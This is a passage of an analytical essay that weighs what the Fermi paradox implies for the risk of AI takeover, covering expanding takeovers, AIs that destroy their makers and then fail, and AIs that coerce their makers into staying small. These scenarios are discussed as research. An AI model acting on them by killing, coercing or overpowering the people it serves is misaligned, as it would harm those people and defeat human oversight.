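The four explanations of an empty sky that we compared earlier each began with 25% credence. After accounting for the silence, we gave 35% to civilisations being rare, 0% to their being common and expanding, 32% to their being common but destroyed, and 32% to their being common and surviving quietly. If we assume humanity is typical, we can turn these credences into a forecast for it. Under the first two hypotheses, 90% of human-stage civilisations expand. Suppose 45% expand through takeover and 45% under the makers' aims, while the remaining 10% end quietly. Under the last two, we can ignore the one civilisation in 10,000 that expands.

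| Outcome for humanity | Before silence | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding takeover | 22.5% | 16% |
| Expansion under human aims | 22.5% | 16% |
| Quiet end | 30% | 36% |
| Quiet survival | 25% | 32% |

For instance, 22.5% is 45% of the first two hypotheses' combined credence of 50%, and 16% is 45% of the remaining 35%.

The chance that humanity is destroyed by any cause falls only slightly, from 52.5% to 51.8%. But the share of that risk that comes from takeover by an AI that expands falls from 43% to 31%. This supports Lewis's claim that silence should lower the share of the risk we attribute to AI, at least for someone who started with these credences and considers only AI that expands.

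Other starting credences can make the effect much larger or almost eliminate it. Each row below gives the starting credences for the four hypotheses in the same order as before.

| Starting credences | Expanding takeover | Quiet end | Quiet survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 44% → 16% | 11% → 36% | 1% → 32% |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 22.5% → 16% | 30% → 36% | 25% → 32% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 36% → 36% | 18% → 18% | 10% → 10% |

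A silent sky should make someone much less worried about an expanding takeover if they had been almost sure that civilisations were common and usually expanded, but it should barely change the estimate of someone who already thought civilisations were rare. The probability of expansion under human aims always changes by the same amount as the probability of takeover, so the first person should also become much less hopeful about human expansion.

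These tables don't give the total risk from AI, because AI would cause only some of the quiet ends. With equal starting credences, the chance of an AI catastrophe of either kind would fall from 37.5% to 34% if AI caused half of them, and from 25.5% to 19.5% if it caused a tenth. We can't infer the right fraction from silence, because a civilisation destroyed by AI-designed weapons would look the same from Earth as one destroyed by an ordinary nuclear war.

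*The Great Filter isn't magic either*, a 2017 post, offers a way to guess which dangers might be the Great Filter. Suppose experts put the overall risk of nuclear war at 10%, and then a new paper shows that they missed many important facts and lowers the estimate to 5%. This should make us more suspicious that nuclear war is the filter. A danger has to destroy something like 99.99% of civilisations to explain the silence, so neither 5% nor 10% is nearly enough. But the paper has shown that the estimates are unreliable, so the true risk might be far higher. A thorough study that firmly established a risk of 20% would make us less suspicious.

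By this reasoning, a late filter should make us worry most about dangers whose size we can't estimate well. The post gives biotechnology as an example, in contrast to asteroids. It says AI is not a Great Filter, for the same reason Lewis gives, but that reason rules out only AI that expands. The risk of AI ending a civilisation without expanding is very hard to estimate, so a late filter should make us more suspicious of it than of asteroids. The argument matters only to the extent that we think civilisations are common, because if they are rare, no danger has to be anywhere near 99.99% lethal to explain the silence.

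### What the self-indication assumption adds

In the example with equal starting credences, SIA almost rules out the hypothesis that civilisations are rare, and raises the credence in a quiet end and in quiet survival to about 50% each. If the few civilisations that still expand are split evenly between expanding takeover and expansion under human aims, the credence in each of those outcomes falls to about 0.005%.

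If we accept SIA and assume that we are not in a simulation, an expanding takeover is therefore much less likely than it would otherwise seem. Humanity's overall chance of destruction also falls slightly, from 52.5% to 50%. This seems to conflict with Olson and Ord's argument that SIA must raise the risk of extinction. They assumed that only survivors expand, so anything that makes expansion less likely is evidence against survival. That assumption fails for an expanding takeover, in which the makers die and the expansion happens anyway.

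In the example where either 90% or 10% of civilisations suffer a takeover, SIA gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to 1/p over a wide range of n. It therefore favours the 10% hypothesis by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7 to 1, which makes us more optimistic about survival. SIA would make us more pessimistic if we were comparing different risks of a quiet end.

All of this depends on leaving simulated observers out of the count, since including them removes SIA's strong support for a late filter.

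### Takeover near or above the speed of light

Lewis's argument requires that we would see an expanding AI takeover. Readers of his original posting, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, suggested reasons we might not. One was that AI might spread too fast for anyone to see it coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, an AI that started on the far side of the Galaxy would reach us only about 100 years after its first light did. If civilisations take less than 200 years to go from being detectable to building such an AI, few would ever see another's.

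Another reader replied that this doesn't help, because being overrun would have prevented our observations just as surely as seeing the AI would. The two readers disagree about whether to count the fact that we haven't been overrun as evidence. If we count it, speed makes no difference, as with expansion in general. But if we take it as given, fast takeovers could be fairly common without our seeing any.

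Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, works out what SIA implies before we look at the sky. If every order of magnitude of n is equally likely, SIA gives each value of np a weight of e^(−np(v/c)³). Multiplying by the chance of seeing none and adding up over all values x of np gives

P(empty sky) = ∫ e^(−x) dx / ∫ e^(−x(v/c)³) dx = (v/c)³

We should then have had only a 12.5% chance of finding an empty sky if AIs spread at half the speed of light, but a 97% chance if they spread at 0.99c. The claim that we would see an AI takeover therefore has a gap if AIs spread very fast. This would require nearly every expanding AI to be that fast and to be able to stop. The reader who proposed this possibility noted that particle accelerators already push particles beyond 99.9% of the speed of light, but had no method for slowing a probe at its destination.

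A 2023 post, *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, supposes that a superintelligent AI could travel faster than light. It could then arrive before its own light did, and might take over the entire universe quite soon after its creation. No observers would exist afterwards, so anyone who does exist would find themselves first, or nearly first, and would see an empty sky. The post suggests that we may be fated to build the AI that does this.

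It also lists weaknesses in its own argument. Faster-than-light travel may be impossible, or possible only through wormholes whose ends must first be towed into place slower than light. The universe may be too big for even an exponentially growing AI to fill. And if the universe is very large, only an implausibly strong early filter could have kept all other civilizations from reaching that stage before us.

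An expansion under the makers' aims at the same speed would also have stopped later civilisations from arising under an empty sky, so again we can't infer from the silence which of the two lies ahead. The post's pessimism comes from the doomsday argument, which SIA cancels. SIA also counts heavily against the whole scenario, because a universe that the first AI takes over contains hardly any civilisations at our stage.

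If fast AI takeover or fast expansion has kept other civilisations out of sight, we learn less from the silence about how common they are. The silence gives us no new reason to think that AI takeover is likely on Earth.

### AI that destroys its makers and then fails

An AI might kill its makers and then stop working, which would count as a quiet end. On Dougan's view, this would happen because machines are tools that stop working without people. A commenter on *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* suggests instead that advanced AIs face extinction risks of their own and might destroy themselves and their surroundings in conflicts with one another.

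Either could happen, but to explain the silence it would have to happen almost every time. Suppose 1,000 civilisations have arisen in our past light cone, and AI destroyed half of them. If even 1% of those AIs survived and expanded, we should expect five of them, and the chance of none would be 0.7%. For silence to have a 50% chance, no more than about one in 700 could have survived and expanded. An AI that expected a war with its rivals would also have a good reason to send copies of itself far away beforehand.

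To act as a Great Filter, an AI catastrophe would also have to do lasting damage. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson argues that a disaster that leaves complex life behind is only a delay. He estimates that Earth will support life for another 1.5 billion years, and thinks animals could again evolve into something as advanced as humans in that time. So if an AI killed every human and then broke down, another advanced species might still evolve on Earth.

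Whether an AI catastrophe only delays expansion from a planet depends on what happens to the civilisations that evolve there later. If AI reliably destroys them too, the planet stays quiet however often intelligence returns. If each attempt takes 100 million years, there is time for 15 more, and if each has a 1% chance of expanding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14%. To keep that total below one in 10,000, each attempt's chance of success would have to be less than about one in 150,000.

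So AI that kills its makers and then fails is a poor explanation for the whole silence. But it could still kill us and leave Earth silent, and the silence of the sky is no reason to lower our estimate of that danger.

### AI that stays small

The last exception to Lewis's argument is an AI that survives but has no interest in space. A commenter on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* argues that this might be the usual result of an accident. People trying to build a safe AI would probably give early versions goals limited to their own planet, and people building military AI would have little reason to make it care about other stars. If such a system went wrong, it might destroy its makers without expanding into space.

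The usual reply is that more energy is useful for almost any goal. The commenter answers that energy from another star is little use for a local goal because it would take so long to arrive. This seems right for a goal the AI can finish quickly, but less so for one it has to protect. In the comments on Lewis's original posting, someone imagines an AI told to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It puts everyone into permanent artificial bliss, blows up the Sun and shuts down. Another commenter points out that an AI trying to maximise its chance of success would also send out probes, in case its work was somehow undone.

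Fear could also keep an AI from expanding. One comment describes a game in which 100 players in separate rooms each choose whether to expand or hide. One player is the strongest, but nobody knows who. If the strongest expands, it wins a large prize and everyone else gets nothing. If the strongest hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and the rest get nothing.

If the large prize is L and the small one is S, a player who expands while everyone else hides has one chance in 100 of being the strongest, so its average winnings are L/100. It does better to keep hiding only if S is greater than L/100. An AI that mainly wants to survive might keep hiding. An AI that wants as much matter and energy as possible would not, since L could be millions of galaxies and S a single star. With one such AI among the hiders, we would expect somebody to have expanded sooner or later.

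*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* claims that AI keeps civilisations small by force. It argues that a civilisation needs enormous computing power before it can expand visibly, and that this computing power will produce general-purpose AI first. Biological civilisations would never restrain themselves for long, so the AI must restrain them by killing, persuading or coercing them. The paper considers coercion the most likely, because killing the makers would not by itself stop the AI from expanding, and persuasion would have to work on everyone forever. It concludes that researchers should be sceptical of plans for AI that helps people pursue their own ambitions, because such AI would already have led to visible expansion elsewhere.

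The post relies on the claim that humanity is unlikely to be first. But we only have to be the first civilisation in our past light cone with a good chance of expanding, not the first in the universe, and that would be quite ordinary if life rarely begins. One commenter points out that we don't see any large AI-based civilisations either, so whether AI dominates its makers is a separate question from whether anyone expands. The post's author replies that a single dominant AI could stick to a policy of staying small more consistently than a biological population could. That is reasonable for one civilisation, but it doesn't explain why the AIs of nearly all civilisations would choose the same policy.

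Enforced restraint does not require AI either. Hanson describes a world government that blocks colonisation because it fears that colonists would escape its control and eventually outgrow it. He doubts that a ban could last as long as the civilisation, but says that too much coordination worries him about as much as too little.

For estimates of AI catastrophe, an AI that stays small is similar to one that fails. If it kills its makers and then lives quietly around one star, silence is no evidence against it. If it keeps them alive but confined, the result looks exactly like a civilization that survives and chooses to stay quiet. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* accepts that an AI might destroy humanity and then vanish before expanding to other stars, but argues that the window for this is narrow. That is a good reason to doubt that most AIs would stop in that window by accident,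 but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI would stay local if its makers had designed its goals to be local.

### Evidence from AI systems themselves

We could ignore the sky and ask what AI is likely to do. Hawthorne et al. analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Grace (2026), in *AI*, gives reasons to think that AI differs from earlier technologies. Until recently, human brains did nearly all useful mental work, so the supply could only increase slowly. AI removes that limit. It also introduces new actors alongside humans, which she calls "new guys".

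Critics of the two-premise argument accept that AI may become extremely powerful but think we can align it with human values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this the alignment survival story in their replies to critics. They doubt it, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with ours.

If AI becomes extremely powerful in most civilisations and usually expands afterwards, silence limits how many such civilisations there have been, whoever is in control. For anyone who thinks civilisations are common, silence is therefore some evidence against the first premise. It is almost no evidence about the second, because powerful AI could have spread widely enough for us to detect whether it destroyed its makers or served them.

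Even modest direct evidence about whether powerful AI would turn against us should count for more than the silence. Suppose researchers test whether an alignment method keeps working as AI systems become more capable, and success is three times as likely if we can avoid a takeover as if we can't. A success would shift the odds by a factor of three. In the earlier example with a wide range for n, silence shifted them by a factor of 1.02, and even SIA by only 1.7.

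The case for giving the indirect evidence more weight is that civilisations may end with little warning. *The Great Filter isn't magic either* describes the filter as the ultimate "outside view", which means judging our prospects by what happened to others in our position rather than by the details of our own case. If nearly all civilisations at our stage died, most presumably thought things were going well. Evidence that doomed civilisations would also have had can't show that we are safe. A commenter on Lewis's original posting says that the direct evidence of our technology and space travel outweighs any anthropic argument, but every civilisation at our stage would have such evidence.

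*Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) applies the same reasoning to our plans. It compares us to a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always expected to find him. If almost every civilisation fails, almost none adopts a plan that works, so our adopting a plan is evidence that it will fail. Suppose only one civilisation in a million survives the Great Filter. If a tenth of them try a certain plan, it can work for at most one in 100,000 of those that try it, however good it looks. It could work reliably only if hardly any civilisation tries it. Knowing about the Great Filter would not make us unusual enough, since many other civilisations would have discovered it too.

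*The Great Filter isn't magic either* replies that whatever destroys civilisations must have an ordinary cause that we can study. Silence rules out a world with no filter, but doesn't change the relative odds of an early and a late one. Even if those odds started at a million to one in favour of a late filter, 20 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely under an early filter, would make them about even. The post argues that we already have some such evidence, because every year without a nuclear war makes it less likely that one is almost inevitable.

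Our survival in the 80 years since the first nuclear weapons is strong evidence against a high annual risk of civilisation-ending war, but only weak evidence against a lower risk that would still end almost every civilisation within 1,000 years. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of surviving those 80 years would be about one in 4,600. If it were 1% a year, the chance would be 45%, but only about one civilisation in 23,000 would last 1,000 years. We have no comparable record for AI that could take over from its makers.

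Direct evidence can still overcome a strong suspicion of a late filter, but only if a doomed civilisation would be unlikely to find such evidence. A well-tested explanation of why a particular AI system will keep to its makers' aims might qualify, if such explanations are hard to get when the danger is real. A general feeling that AI development is going well would not. People who reject SIA, or who think it mainly tells us we are in a simulation, have no million-to-one odds to overcome.
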